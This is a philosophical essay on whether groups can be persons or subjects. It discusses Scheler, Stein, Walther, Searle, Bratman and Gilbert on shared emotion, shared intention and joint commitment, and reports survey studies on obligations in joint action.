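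Scheler responded to Hartmann in his 1926 preface to the third edition of *Formalism*. He blamed Hartmann's objection on an excessive objectivism. Hartmann thought that values exist in themselves, whether or not anyone performs the acts that grasp them, and Scheler believed that this had blinded him to the historical and social nature of human life. Scheler wrote that man "breathes" only in history and society. He was accusing Hartmann more than answering him, since someone can believe that people are thoroughly social and still deny that societies are persons.

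Hartmann took more or less that position in 1933, in *Das Problem des geistigen Seins*. He now gave a large role to objective spirit, a term he took from Hegel. According to Da Re, one example is a legal institution that remains in force after people have forgotten how it began. Objective spirit changes and shapes everyone who grows up in it, and it belongs to no one in particular. But it has no consciousness, so it can't love, hate or take on guilt. Hartmann still refused to call a people or a culture a person, because the word suggests an analogy with a human individual.

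This seems a better theory than simply denying that there are collective persons. It allows for a common life that outlasts its members and is more than their sum, but not for a group that can answer for itself, which Hartmann thought only an individual could do. Da Re suggests that Scheler could easily have agreed that only individuals are moral subjects. That is hard to reconcile with a passage Szanto quotes, in which Scheler says that a collective person is responsible for itself as well as for its members.

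### The compositional fallacy

Szanto is sympathetic to Scheler, but he too thinks that Scheler sometimes commits a compositional fallacy. It would be a simple case of this fallacy to argue that a team must be good because each of its players is. Szanto's objection is to inferring, from the fact that several people's mental lives fit closely together, that there is one further thing that has this mental life. He finds this inference in a 1916 essay where Scheler describes the war as a communal experience. Scheler says there that the collective person becomes visible in such experiences, as a balloonist suddenly sees one city where before he saw streets, people and carriages.

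Gilbert Ryle later used a similar example to make the opposite point. A visitor to Oxford sees the colleges and libraries and then asks to see the University. In Ryle's view, he is wrong to expect another building, because the University is just the way everything he has seen is organised. The balloonist likewise learns how the streets fit together, and he has no reason to think he has discovered something that acts.

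Szanto's other piece of evidence is weaker. He cites Scheler's claim that individuals can have dealings in society only if they already belong to a community, which they do not themselves form. Scheler is asking what has to be in place before strangers can, for example, make a contract, and part of the answer might be that they already trust people to keep their word. We may doubt that the rest of the answer is a collective person, but Scheler would not commit a fallacy of composition by saying it is, because he is not inferring from parts to a whole.

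Scheler could also reply that he makes no inference. He calls the collective person a "lived reality" and says that we need inference only to find out what in particular it experiences. He could add that persons do not make up a collective person as parts make up a machine, since Szanto himself reads him as holding that each member is a complete person in her own right. These replies answer the charge of bad reasoning, but people can be wrong about what they seem to experience directly. A man alone in a house at night may feel that someone else is in the room, and he can check by turning on the light. Scheler does not explain how someone who feels at one with her nation in wartime could check whether there is a collective person there.

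## Shared experience and the four kinds of social unity

In *Formalism*, Scheler sorts groups into four kinds by how their members experience one another: the mass, the life-community, the society and the collective person. He counts only the last as a person, and he does not think that every feeling of oneness reveals one. People who cheer in the street when a war breaks out may be only a mass, however strongly they feel that the nation is acting through them.

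Scheler sorts groups by how their members share experience, rather than by their purposes or how they make decisions. According to *Genealogy of collective intentionality*, he thinks a human being loves before she wills, and wills before she thinks. If he is right, we should learn more about a group from what its members feel together than from what it has decided.

### From the mass to the collective person

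A mass forms by contagion. In a chapter of *Max Scheler and the Emotional Turn*, edited by Cusinato and Bruttomesso (2015), Alessandro Salice gives the example of someone who talks to a sad person and becomes sad herself without noticing where the mood came from. She takes the sadness for her own and can discover its origin only by reasoning about causes. Similarly, people in a panic run because others are running. Scheler thought that a crowd in this state can do things that none of its members intended and for which none of them accepts responsibility. So he says that a mass has a reality and laws of its own but no responsible will.

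Allport thought that such a crowd contains only excited individuals. He and Scheler may disagree less than it seems, because a crowd can have "a reality of its own" in this sense without being an object in addition to its members. A traffic jam, for example, can move backwards along a road while every car in it moves forwards, and nobody infers that the jam is an object in addition to the cars.

Members of a life-community, such as a family, a tribe or a people, understand one another, but they don't need a separate act of understanding before they can share an experience. When bad news reaches a family at dinner, the mood at the table changes at once, without anyone first noticing his own alarm and then inferring the others' alarm from their faces. Scheler holds that people in a life-community do not separate their own experiences from those of the others. They share customs and strivings,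 and they trust each other as a matter of course. But he denies that a life-community has a single will that can choose its aims and take responsibility for them. If a family decides to emigrate, he would presumably say that particular members made the decision.

A society consists of people who meet as strangers. Each starts from her own point of view and has to work out what the others think from what they say and do. Someone who buys a used car, for example, watches the seller for signs that he is hiding something and asks for a written guarantee. Scheler thinks that distrust is the normal attitude in a society, and that promises and contracts hold it together. Its members must be adults who can look after their own interests, whereas a baby can belong to a family. He denies that a society has any reality besides these individuals and their relations. Its members may vote and treat the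 majority's choice as the will of all, but he regards this common will as a fiction.

This is more or less the atomists' picture of social life. Scheler rejected the theory that we know other minds by analogy, but he thought people in a society do rely on such inferences. On his scheme, atomists correctly describe one kind of group but mistake it for the only kind.

The members of a collective person are as independent as the members of a society. Each experiences herself as a distinct individual and answers for what she does. But they also live through things together, as a family does. A collective person has features of both society and life-community, but Scheler denies that it is just a mixture of the two. His model is the Christian idea of a church in which every soul is unique and involved in the salvation of all the others.

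| Kind of unity | How members understand one another | Does the group have a reality of its own? | Does it have a responsible will? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | They don't; feelings spread by contagion and unthinking imitation | Yes, with its own laws of behaviour | No |
| Life-community | Immediately, in the course of experiencing something together | Yes, as a common stream of experience | No; it has common strivings but no will that chooses its aims |
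| Society | By inference, and through promises and contracts | No, only individuals and their relations | No; each individual answers for herself |
| Collective person | As independent persons who live through things with one another | Yes, as an individual person | Yes |

These are pure types, and most actual groups mix them. A regiment can panic like a mass, and its soldiers can be as close as brothers even if each joined by signing a contract.

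With this classification, Scheler can partly explain how a woman could check whether the unity she feels with her nation in wartime is more than an illusion. She could ask whether she still experiences herself as an independent person, and whether she understands what the people around her feel and why. But by Scheler's own account, people who catch a feeling by contagion take it for their own, so a woman carried away by the crowd might sincerely answer yes to both questions.

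### Nation, state, church and company

Scheler requires three things of a collective person besides shared experience among its members. It must be a single centre of acts, as an individual person is. It must also be directed towards values of every kind, not only towards one purpose, and be sovereign over narrower groups such as families, clubs and firms.

The second condition depends on his ranking of values. He puts the agreeable and the useful lowest, followed by vital values, such as health and vigour, spiritual values, such as beauty, justice and knowledge, and then the holy. Scheler associates societies with the agreeable and the useful, life-communities with vital values, and collective persons with the two highest kinds. This seems to conflict with the demand that a collective person be directed towards all kinds of value. He presumably means that a nation may put culture first,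 and a church holiness, but that neither can ignore the other kinds, whereas a chess club can ignore most of them.

Scheler counts nations as collective persons because of their culture. Poland is a good test, because from 1795 to 1918 the Poles had no state of their own. They continued to write poetry, worship, teach their children and argue about what it meant to be Polish, so the nation could meet the condition about values. Its sovereignty is harder to defend, because three empires ruled its territory. Scheler could reply that a nation needs sovereignty only in matters of culture, and that the tsar did not set the standards for Polish poetry. But nobody could decide anything on behalf of all Poles during those years. If the nation was still a single centre of acts, Scheler must mean by "centre" something other than a place where decisions are made.

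Of all groups, a state has the best claim to a will, because it makes laws, signs treaties and overrules firms and families. Yet Scheler treats the nation and the church, but not the state, as purely spiritual collective persons. He thinks a state is mainly concerned with law, power and welfare, and cannot create a culture or a faith by giving orders. Separating state from nation helps him describe a country like Austria-Hungary, which in 1914 was one state with many nations. A Czech in Prague could belong to two collective persons at once, the state and the Czech nation. But the state could conscript him to fight for aims that many Czechs did not share, and it claimed a sovereignty that was not limited to one part of his life. Scheler therefore needs to explain which collective person has final authority when both make a claim on the same man. Saying that each is sovereign in its own sphere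 does not settle this.

The church fits the condition about values best. It is devoted to the holy and claims to teach how health, justice and knowledge bear on salvation. Its unity is harder to establish, because from 1378 to 1417 the Catholic Church had two rival popes, and towards the end three. England obeyed the pope in Rome while France, for most of that time, obeyed the one in Avignon. If a single centre of acts requires a single authority, the church was not a person for almost forty years. If it requires only that Catholics went on thinking of themselves as one church, a sceptic will reply that each of them held this belief, and that people can hold the same belief without forming a person.

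Scheler's conditions give nearly the opposite result for a business company. A company can act in its own name, and the minutes of its board record what it decided. But people join it by contract, it exists mainly to produce things that are useful or profitable, and it has to obey the state. So on his scheme it is a society, with no reality of its own, and its "will" is a manner of speaking about directors and shareholders. Friendships may turn one of its offices into something like a life-community, but that doesn't make the company a person, and the company could still close the office.

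By the time Scheler wrote, the electrical company Siemens had outlived its founder and had contracts and factories all over the world. Strangely, it has no reality of its own on his scheme, while a crowd that panics for five minutes does. Partitioned Poland counts as a person, even though it could not sign a contract. Scheler's conditions evidently pick out groups whose common life is broad and, in his view, valuable, rather than groups that can form aims and carry them out. Someone who thinks Siemens is an agent because of how its decisions are organised may not be contradicting him, since she may mean something different by calling a group real.

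### One grief or two

Scheler thought people could live through something together in a stronger sense than having similar experiences at the same time. His best-known example, from his book on sympathy, is of two parents standing beside the body of their child, who "feel in common the 'same' sorrow, the 'same' anguish". The first version of the book came out in 1913, before he had published his theory of collective persons.

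A friend who visits the parents is sorry about their grief, while they are grieving over the child. Scheler adds that people can share mental suffering in this way, but not physical pain. If both parents burn a hand on the same stove, each feels a separate pain.

Scheler seems right that when two parents grieve together, there is more to it than each parent's grief and knowledge of the other's. Suppose the parents divorced years ago and no longer speak. At their child's funeral, they stand on opposite sides of the grave. Each grieves and can see that the other does too, but they are not grieving together.

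Something is missing, but it need not be a single experience. Scheler put the word "same" in quotation marks, and the word is ambiguous. Two people can read the same book in different copies, but if they sleep in the same bed, there is only one bed. The parents' griefs are the same at least in the first sense, since both are about the same death and what it has taken from them. Scheler needs a further argument to show that there is only one grief.

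Salice observes that sharing often means several people have one thing between them. Siblings can share a toy, and several people can share a debt. In *Plural Action* (2009), the philosopher Hans Bernhard Schmid argues that feelings can be shared in this sense, so that when people share a feeling, they all take part in literally one episode of feeling. He thinks philosophers have too readily assumed that a feeling can belong to only one individual.

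Schmid later developed an account of how such a feeling belongs to several people. A man with an itch is aware of it as his from the start, without having to work out whose it is. Schmid holds that people who feel something together can be aware of it as *theirs* just as immediately. He calls this plural self-awareness, and he takes the "we" in it to be the participants together, not some being above them. So the parents' single grief would have two owners, as a joint debt has two debtors, and would not require a third subject.

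Salice raises a difficulty for anyone who believes in a group mind. If two people's minds were fused, each would have access to the other's experiences from within, but only the father has that kind of access to what he feels. Schmid does not believe in fused minds, but the difficulty affects his view too. If there is one grief and the mother is aware of it from within, it is hard to see why she isn't aware of all of it. It doesn't seem to help to say that the parents have two perspectives on the same grief. A grief consists largely of what it is like for someone to feel it, so two different perspectives on a grief look very much like two griefs. People on two hills can have two views of the same valley because the valley would be there even if nobody looked at it.

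There is also a logical problem. Call the mother's grief *m* and the father's *f*. If they are one and the same episode, then whatever is true of one is true of the other, for any property F:

*m* = *f* → (F(*m*) ↔ F(*f*)).

Suppose the father falls asleep at midnight while the mother lies awake in anguish. Her grief is vivid at that moment and his is not, so *m* and *f* cannot be the same episode. A defender of the one-experience reading can consistently say that *m* and *f* are parts of a larger episode, much as a single road can be wide in one town and narrow in the next. But each part is then an experience that somebody has, so there are at least two experiences, and the only remaining dispute is whether they make up a third.

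On the rival reading, the parents have two griefs that depend on each other. Each parent grieves with the other, and each one's grief would be different if the other were not grieving with them. The griefs are like two playing cards that lean together, which are still two cards even though neither would stand up alone. This reading explains the case of the divorced parents as one where that dependence is missing. If either of them left the funeral early, the other's grief would go on much as before.

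On the interlocking reading, the parents' grief can be collective in more ways than this. In their *Introduction* to a set of papers on the philosopher Edith Stein, Szanto and Moran (2015) explain that theorists disagree about what makes an intention shared. Some say it is what people intend, some say it is the "we" form in which they intend it, and some say it is a plural subject who does the intending. Szanto and Moran add that these answers can build on one another. The parents can mourn the same death, and each can mourn it as something that has happened to "us", without forming a single subject who mourns.

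Szanto and Moran also report an argument by the Danish philosopher Dan Zahavi that complex forms of "we" presuppose simpler face-to-face encounters in which one person empathises with another, that is, is aware of an experience as the other person's. If Zahavi is right, people who say "we" must already be able to tell themselves apart, which fits the interlocking reading better than the one-experience reading. His argument also casts some doubt on Scheler's description of the life-community. People who made no distinction between their own experiences and other people's could hardly understand one another, since there would be no other person for them to understand.

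Cases of deception are less decisive. Suppose the father feels mostly relief after a long illness and only pretends to grieve, while the mother still thinks of the grief as theirs. On the interlocking reading, she has a grief of her own and a false belief about his. Schmid can say that she only seems to share a feeling, just as someone can seem to see a friend across the street when nobody is there. People do see their friends at other times, so the possibility of error doesn't refute him. But since the mother can be mistaken, her sense of "our grief" cannot by itself prove that she and the father have one experience between them.

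The interlocking reading therefore seems better. It accounts for the difference between grieving together and grieving side by side without requiring anyone to feel what happens in another person's mind. Salice holds that Scheler's descriptions can support a robustly collective account of shared emotion with no collective subject, though he leaves open whether Scheler would have accepted it. Even if Schmid is right about the number of griefs, the example would not establish a collective person, because the parents belong to a family, which for Scheler is a life-community and has no responsible will.

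### A troop mourns its leader

Edith Stein (1891–1942), a former assistant to Husserl who had served as a nurse in the First World War, considered a larger group in her 1922 study of individual and community. She imagines a soldier whose troop has lost its leader, and compares his grief with the grief he would feel for a personal friend. She thinks the two differ in who is grieving, how the experience is made up, and which stream of experience it belongs to.

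The soldier feels the grief himself, but he feels it as "ours" and takes part in it as a member of the troop. According to Stein, this "we" includes the men grieving with him, those who have not yet heard the news, and even those who served in the troop earlier or will join it later. The soldiers who grieve do so on behalf of all of them.

Stein can say this because she distinguishes the meaning of a grief from the way it feels to each person. One soldier may be distraught and another numb, but both experiences are about the same loss, and it is a loss to the troop, whether or not every soldier liked the man. Their feelings have a common core of meaning, although each has its own colouring. We could similarly distinguish the parents' loss, which is the same for both, from how they feel it, which may differ from one hour to the next.

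This is a plausible account of how a troop can be in mourning when some of its men are not. But the troop's mourning looks less like an experience as Stein includes more of its men. A man who is asleep in a distant barracks and has heard nothing may belong to a troop in mourning, but he does not experience mourning. The soldiers who grieve represent him, much as an ambassador who signs a treaty represents people who have never read it and did not experience signing it.

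Stein also believes that communities can be more or less vigorous. Lebech's *Study Guide to Edith Stein's Philosophy of Psychology and the Humanities* explains that in Stein's psychology each person has a limited supply of "life-power", which we notice when we feel fresh or tired. Experiences use it up, and things that matter to us add to it. Stein applied the idea to groups too and, according to Lebech, distinguished kinds of community partly by how much of this energy their members share. An exhausted troop might recover when a few lively recruits arrive. Stein admits that nobody can measure life-power, so the idea is more a description than a theory of something most people have noticed in offices and school classes. An atomist can describe the same thing by saying that cheerful people cheer others up.

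Stein calls the community a subject of experience but denies that it has an "I" of its own, corresponding to the "I" of an individual. Lebech writes that, for Stein, people have communal experiences from within their personal experience. She also reports Stein's view that one person's stream of experience is a single stream because there is one "I" for whom it flows. The troop has no such "I", so its experiences must belong together for some other reason. Stein's notion of motivation may provide one. She uses the word for the way one act arises from another because of the first act's meaning, as when someone is angry because of what she has just understood. This can also happen between people. One soldier's report of the death gives another a reason to take command, and his order gives a third a reason to stay at his post.

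Lebech infers that a person fully knows what she thinks about something only after she has worked out what others think and assessed it critically. Until then she may just be repeating the opinions of the people around her. So a soldier needs to distinguish the troop's grief from his own before he can be sure that he has a grief of his own. This suggests that individuals and communities become distinct in experience at the same time, but it doesn't imply that a community is an additional person.

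Timothy Burns draws on Stein for a bolder conclusion about groups. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds, roughly, that people form a group only if they see themselves as belonging to a "we". Burns, following Gilbert, calls this view intentionalism. He argues that it is false because a plural subject can exist even if its members do not meet Gilbert's requirements. Stein's work probably appealed to him because her "we" includes absent and future members. But Burns assumes, as do both sides of the debate over intentionalism, that irreducibly social agents exist. His argument concerns what such agents must be like if they exist, so it gives an atomist no reason to believe in them.

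### Walther's feeling of union

Gerda Walther (1897–1977), who studied with Husserl, published a book-length essay on the ontology of social communities in 1923. She asks what people need to form a community, using the example of labourers from different countries putting up a building. They have no common language, but one passes the bricks and another lays them. They have the same goal, and each adjusts his work to what the others do, but each might think of the others as part of the equipment. Walther says they are not yet a community, because they do not feel that they belong together.

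She calls what they lack inner union, a feeling of belonging with the others that need not be strong or even conscious. People may notice it only when someone insults a colleague and they are offended. Walther thought that it usually grows by habit and remains in the background. It can also extend to people one has never met. A stamp collector, for example, may feel united with all other stamp collectors.

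Walther then describes an experience that two united people share. To use Scheler's example, the mother and father both grieve over the child. Each empathises with the other's grief, feels united with the other in grieving, and is aware that the other feels united too. Walther does not suppose that people go through this step by step, but if any part is missing, something goes wrong that we can recognise. Without empathy, the mother would not know that the father was grieving. Without union, they would be like the divorced parents at the grave. If only the mother felt united with the father, she would be like an admirer who feels close to a singer who has never heard of her.

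This is an interlocking account, and it meets Scheler's objection that adding knowledge to two separate griefs cannot explain grieving together. Besides knowledge, Walther relies on the feeling of union, which changes each person's experience from within, so that the mother grieves as one of the two of them. Walther says that such an experience comes from the others "in me" as well as from myself. This seems better read as a description of how the mother's grief feels to her than as a literal claim that the father is inside her mind, because Walther treats the father's grief as something she has to grasp by empathy.

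Walther also denies that there is a communal "I" behind the individual ones, and she thinks a community feels and acts only through its members. Union requires several people, since nobody can feel united with someone she is not distinct from. Stein and Walther both allow for a "we" that is more than a number of separate people, but neither accepts a further self that has the group's experiences, which Scheler's theory of the collective person requires.

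Their accounts also raise doubt about how much a group's actions depend on shared feeling. Walther's labourers do not form a community, but they finish the building, and they could hardly do so by accident. Each must have some idea of what the others will do and must intend to do his own part.

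## Shared intention and joint commitment

Walther's labourers put up a building without feeling united, so perhaps acting together depends on what people intend. Many philosophers have pursued this idea since the late 1980s, most of them hoping to do without a group subject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, most of them accept some version of two claims that are hard to combine. One is that a shared intention is more than the sum of several people's individual intentions. The other is that every intention belongs to some individual, so minds do not fuse when people share an intention.

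### "We intend" in a single head

Searle's dancers make the same movements as the people who run from the rain. In *Collective Intentions and Actions* (1990), he places the difference in the mind of each dancer, who has an intention of the form "we intend". He regards this as a basic attitude that no combination of "I intend" and beliefs about other people can replace. Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, quotes two constraints that Searle puts on any account of such intentions. The account must not imply a group mind, because society consists only of individuals, and it must not make what someone intends depend on whether she is right about her surroundings. So a dancer who hallucinated the rest of the company would still intend that "we" perform the piece.

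Searle argues for the basic attitude by comparing two classes of business graduates. In the first, everyone has read Adam Smith and decides to help humanity by getting as rich as possible, knowing that the others have decided the same. In the second, the graduates meet and make a pact to do this. Only the second class is doing it together, although the members of both have the same goal and know the same things about each other. Searle was arguing against an earlier analysis by the Finnish philosopher Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller, which used only individual intentions and mutual beliefs. But the pact also gives the members of the second class obligations to one another, and these could explain the difference just as well as a special attitude could.

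Searle's other main example is two cooks making hollandaise sauce, one pouring while the other stirs. He argues that each cook has to intend his own contribution as part of what "we" are doing. It isn't enough for each to intend his own action, since one might just have noticed the other pouring and taken the opportunity to stir.

This seems right as a description, but it explains little. Zaibert, in *Collective Intentions and Collective Intentionality* (2003), complains that we learn little from hearing that the capacity to intend collectively is innate and irreducible. Ludwig finds it unclear what state Searle attributes to a cook when he says the cook has the intention "we intend", because the cook is not the group. Ludwig suggests that the cook has an ordinary intention with an unusual content: "I intend that we make the sauce". On this reading, the "we" is part of what the cook intends,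 so the account doesn't need a second kind of intending.

The hallucinating dancer intends what the real dancers intend, but she isn't dancing with anyone. So acting together must also depend on how people's intentions are related, and Searle says much less about that.

### Two people paint a house

Bratman studied how individuals' intentions connect to form a shared intention in papers of the early 1990s and in *Shared Agency* (2014). He starts from a theory of what intentions do for one person. Someone who intends to paint her house on Saturday has a plan, which gives her reason to buy the paint on Friday and to turn down a lunch invitation for Saturday. Bratman thinks that plans of this familiar kind are enough for a shared intention if several people's plans connect in the right way.

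Suppose Ruth and Tom own a house. In a slightly simplified form of Bratman's account, they share an intention to paint it if four conditions hold:

1. Ruth intends that they paint the house, and so does Tom.
2. Each intends that they do it partly because of the other's intention.
3. Each intends that they do it by way of plans that mesh.
4. All of this is common knowledge between them.

By the first condition, Ruth intends that she and Tom paint the house, not just that she paint the front while Tom happens to paint the back. She therefore has a reason to lend Tom her ladder if he has none. If she cared only about the front, his lack of a ladder would not matter to her.

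The second condition excludes force and trickery. Bratman imagines a gangster who intends that "we" go to New York, and plans to do this by throwing the other man into the boot of his car. They will both get there, but they will not have shared an intention to go.

Plans mesh if it is possible to carry out all of them. If Ruth insists on red all over and Tom insists on blue, their plans don't mesh, even if both want the house painted. They don't need to have settled the colour yet, but they must intend to end up with plans that mesh. They can also have different reasons for painting the house. Ruth may hope to sell it, while Tom may be tired of the neighbours' remarks.

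Common knowledge means that each person knows of the other's intention, each knows that the other knows, and so on. Ruth and Tom can then bargain openly about the colour and divide the walls between them. In his book, Bratman adds that each must respond to the other as they work, and that each one's intention must persist partly because the other's does. This resembles the interlocking account of the grieving parents, except that it concerns plans instead of feelings.

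David Velleman questions whether Ruth can intend what *they* will do, when Tom's share is up to him. He argues that to intend something is to settle it, so if Ruth has already settled that they will paint, there is nothing left for Tom to settle. Bratman replies that Ruth can intend that they paint as long as she has good reason to expect that Tom will intend it too, partly in response to her. People do plan this way. For example, someone who sends out invitations intends to hold a dinner party, though every guest is free to refuse.

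Young children are a harder case for Bratman's account. *Genealogy of collective intentionality* summarises work by the psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues, who find that children begin to form common intentions and divide up plans of action at about twelve to fourteen months. Children that young probably do not have intentions about another person's intentions. Bratman can answer that his conditions are sufficient for sharing an intention and that there may be other ways to do it. But he then needs another account of how toddlers share intentions, and that account might fit many adults too.

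The most familiar charge against Bratman is circularity. His first condition mentions an intention that "we paint the house". If this means that we paint it *together*, as the dancers dance together, he has used the idea he set out to explain.

Bratman replies that we can describe the activity in a way that is neutral about cooperation. Suppose a landlord hires two painters who never meet. One works by day and the other by night, and each thinks somebody is interfering with his work. They paint the house, but they do not cooperate. The first condition requires Ruth to intend only that she and Tom paint the house in this neutral sense. The other conditions make the activity cooperative.

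The reply works for the house, for carrying a table, and even for the dancers, whose steps the people in the rain reproduced by accident. It is harder to apply to getting married, because two people can't marry by accident while each pursues a private project. Bratman could say that the couple rely on an existing institution, which we should explain first. That would remove the circularity, but some of what people do together would then depend on more than their interlocking plans. Bratman still seems to have shown that we can explain acting together without a group subject, at least in simple cases.

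### Two people take a walk

On Bratman's account, Tom can end the shared intention by changing his mind, because the first condition then fails. Ruth may have a complaint if he had led her to rely on him, but only an ordinary moral one. Margaret Gilbert thinks this account leaves out something essential to acting together.

*Normativity in joint action* (Gomez-Lavin and Rachar 2019) uses an example from Gilbert's work. Heinrich and Andrea are out for a walk when Heinrich claps his hand to his brow, says "Oh no!" and walks rapidly away. Even if Andrea is not sorry to see him go, Gilbert thinks she will understand that he has made a mistake, simply because they were walking together. Andrea had a right to his company, and she has the standing to rebuke him for leaving as he did.

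Gilbert distinguishes having the standing to criticize someone from being justified in doing so. If Andrea knows that the slightest criticism will cause Heinrich a crisis of conscience, she should probably say nothing, but she still has a standing to criticize him that a stranger on a nearby bench lacks.

Gilbert explains this standing by a joint commitment, which *Why We Need a New Normativism about Collective Action* (Gomez-Lavin and Rachar 2021) sets out in detail. Heinrich and Andrea make one when each expresses readiness to be committed with the other and both know it, as when one says "Shall we go for a walk?" and the other says "Let's". If Heinrich had decided to walk by himself, he could have changed his mind alone, but a joint commitment belongs to both of them, so they can only cancel it together. If he leaves without Andrea's agreement or some special understanding about leaving,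 he violates the commitment, which remains in force. According to Gilbert, he owes his part to Andrea in particular, and this obligation is not a moral one, so it would hold even if they were on their way to rob a bank.

It also follows that people can share an intention that none of them has individually. Gilbert describes Ned and Olive, who plan to hike to the top of a hill. On the way up, Ned secretly decides to go only halfway. When a friend asks how far they are going, Olive says that they intend to reach the top, and Gilbert thinks this is true. Gilbert would say the same if Olive had secretly given up as well. Bratman thinks the shared intention ended when Ned changed his mind.

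Gilbert calls people who are jointly committed to doing something "as a body" a plural subject. By this definition, Heinrich and Andrea are the plural subject of their walk from the moment they are jointly committed until they release each other, and nothing further has to come into existence. The phrase still suggests an additional being, and Konzelmann Ziv, in *Knowledge, Emotion, Value and Inner Normativity*, notes that Gilbert sometimes says we might call the unit a "person". Elsewhere, Gilbert reserves "personal" for the attitudes of the individual members.

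A joint commitment, like a joint debt, can belong only to the two people who share it, even though it is not reducible to a personal commitment from each. This theory conflicts with the atomist view that a group is only a set of separate wills, but it does not support the idea that a group is a subject distinct from its members.

Konzelmann Ziv also doubts that people can jointly commit to feeling something, because they can hardly decide to have an emotion. If she is right, Gilbert's theory explains shared activities, such as hiking, better than shared emotions, such as grief. Scheler, who put love before will, would have considered this a serious limitation.

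Tuomela's later work lies between these positions. He distinguishes cooperating in the I-mode from cooperating in the we-mode. Two neighbours who dig a ditch in the I-mode each do it to keep their own cellar dry. In the we-mode, each digs because it is the group's project, is committed to it along with the other, and counts the goal as achieved for herself only if it is achieved for both. Szanto and Moran class Tuomela with Searle because both put the "we" into the manner of intending, but Tuomela says more than Searle about what belonging to a group involves. As Konzelmann Ziv reads him, a group can have an ethos, made up of its goals, values, norms and beliefs, which he explains through the members' attitudes and their relations as members. He does not infer from a group's having an ethos that it is a person.

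### What people expect of a walking partner

Bratman answers Gilbert with his own example of two people walking together. They notice each other on Fifth Avenue in New York at 65th Street, chat as they walk, and part at 59th Street. He thinks they briefly share an intention to walk together, but he finds it strained to insist that neither may leave without the other's permission.

Gilbert says that she relies on informal observation, including of herself, so the two philosophers could not resolve their disagreement. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar presented such stories to nearly 900 American adults in six online studies. Within each study, different people read different versions of a story and answered questions on scales from 0 to 6.

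In the first study, with 153 people, Will's car has broken down. Alexander either walks past, or pushes the car for a few seconds and leaves in silence, or offers to help, pushes for many minutes and leaves in silence. The median rating for how far the two men acted together was 0, 3 and 4.5 in the three versions, respectively. The median rating for Alexander's obligation to tell Will he was leaving was 0 when he walked past, 4 when he helped briefly and 3.5 when he helped for longer. Ratings of his obligation to help did not differ significantly between versions. People seem to think that Alexander acquires a new duty by joining in, though a man who only walks past has no departure to announce.

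Two further studies used Bratman's Fifth Avenue walk. Readers thought the person who left had more of an obligation to say so if the pair had been chatting than if they had merely happened to walk side by side. Chatting also strengthened the other person's right to "call out" the one who left, but this effect was much weaker. The median rose from 0 to 1, so most people saw little of the standing to rebuke that Gilbert describes.

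Gomez-Lavin and Rachar then tested whether people believe there is a duty to ask permission, as Gilbert's theory implies. They gave 214 people the same scenario about a walk and added a version in which the walkers exchange promises.

| Version of the walk | How far they acted together (median) | Whether the one who leaves has to seek permission (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side by chance | 1 | 0 |
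| They notice each other and chat | 2.5 | 0 |
| They also laugh and keep pace | 4 | 1 |
| They exchange promises | 4 | 3 |

In a second study, 192 people read only the version with the chat. The median rating was 5 for a duty to give notice and 1 for a duty to seek permission. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar conclude that acting together creates a duty to give notice, and that the duty to seek permission comes from promising.

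The philosopher Guido Löhr objected to the wording of Gomez-Lavin and Rachar's questions. They had asked whether the walker "should" give notice but whether he "has to" seek permission, and there are many things we should do but don't have to. In *Response to Löhr* (2023), they repeated the permission question with "should" and 101 new participants. The median rating was 0.15 for the chatting pair and 4 for the pair who had promised. The earlier ratings they used for comparison came from different people on another website, but the original wording clearly did not hide a widespread belief that one should ask permission.

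These results count against Gilbert, though she has two possible replies. Her rule applies only where there are no special understandings, and perhaps everyone understands that an acquaintance met on the street may leave at any time. "I must be off" can also be a way of asking to be released, as Gomez-Lavin and Rachar acknowledge. But Gilbert offers walks as examples in which anyone can see the obligation, so she can't easily explain away the answers of people who don't see it.

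Gomez-Lavin and Rachar also think their findings count against Bratman. But in the Fifth Avenue case he denied an obligation not to leave without permission, and most of their participants agree with him. The duty to give notice is harder for him to explain. If Tom ends the shared intention just by changing his mind, that intention can't be the source of his duty to tell Ruth afterwards. Bratman would have to derive the duty from her reliance on him, or from good manners, as Löhr suggested he might.

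Stories about crime can help separate this duty from ordinary morality, since nobody has a moral duty to help with a robbery. In the sixth of the original studies, two men are breaking into a cash machine when the one holding the bag walks off. The median rating for his obligation to tell his partner was 5, compared with 0 for two strangers catching notes from a faulty machine. To test whether the crime itself explained this result, Gomez-Lavin and Rachar (*Collective Action, Morality and Friendship*, 2024) had 326 people read either these stories or new ones in which the characters return the money to the bank. The median for the robbers was again 5. For an honest pair with a joint plan it was 2, not significantly higher than the 1 for honest strangers.

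That is hard to reconcile with the claim that acting together always creates a duty to give notice. Gomez-Lavin and Rachar suggest that robbers have more to lose if a partner deserts, or that readers imagine them planning the robbery beforehand. On either explanation, the duty depends in large part on the circumstances in which people act together.

Michael and Butterfill (2022), in *Intuitions about Joint Commitment*, tested the hill example with a version in which both Ned and Olive have secretly decided to turn back early. They asked 92 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that Olive was accurate in saying "Our intention is to hike to the top of the hill". The mean was 2.43, compared with 4.56 when neither had changed their mind and 2.86 when the two were hiking separately. Participants gave similar answers when asked whether the pair had a commitment to reach the top (2.43,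 compared with 4.08 and 2.89), which suggests that they weren't just marking Olive down for being insincere. Ratings of obligation hardly varied between the stories. Michael and Butterfill conclude that intuitions, even from a large sample, may be a poor basis for a theory of joint action.

Their caution is reasonable, since a survey can show what people mean by "together" but not whether a group subject exists. Some other evidence suggests that the link between joint action and obligation is more than a matter of how people talk. Tomasello (2019) argues that children first show a sense of obligation in joint activities with a partner, and only later towards members of their own group in general. This supports Gilbert's view that acting together and accountability are closely connected, even if she makes the obligations too strict. But it does not favour her account over the view that children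 learn from such activities what it is to rely on another person.

### A contract to keep contracts

In *Formalism*, Scheler argues that dealings between strangers presuppose a community, because the duty to keep a contract must come from something other than a contract. If it came from a second contract, in which the parties agree to keep the first, they would need a third to make the second binding, and so on without end. Without a duty from another source, Scheler says, each party would only be expressing a momentary willingness to do something if the other does something too.

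He traces the duty to the solidarity of a life-community, whose members answer for one another before they have agreed to anything. He concludes that a society cannot exist without a life-community, although a life-community can exist without a society.

The regress argument is sound, but it shows only that the duty to keep agreements comes from something other than a contract. Hobbes had already made keeping agreements a law of nature. David Hume held that promising rests on a convention, which people come to follow because it serves their interests, much as two men in a boat fall into rowing in time without having promised to. Reinach held that the promise itself creates the duty. Scheler would have to show that each of these explanations tacitly relies on a community.

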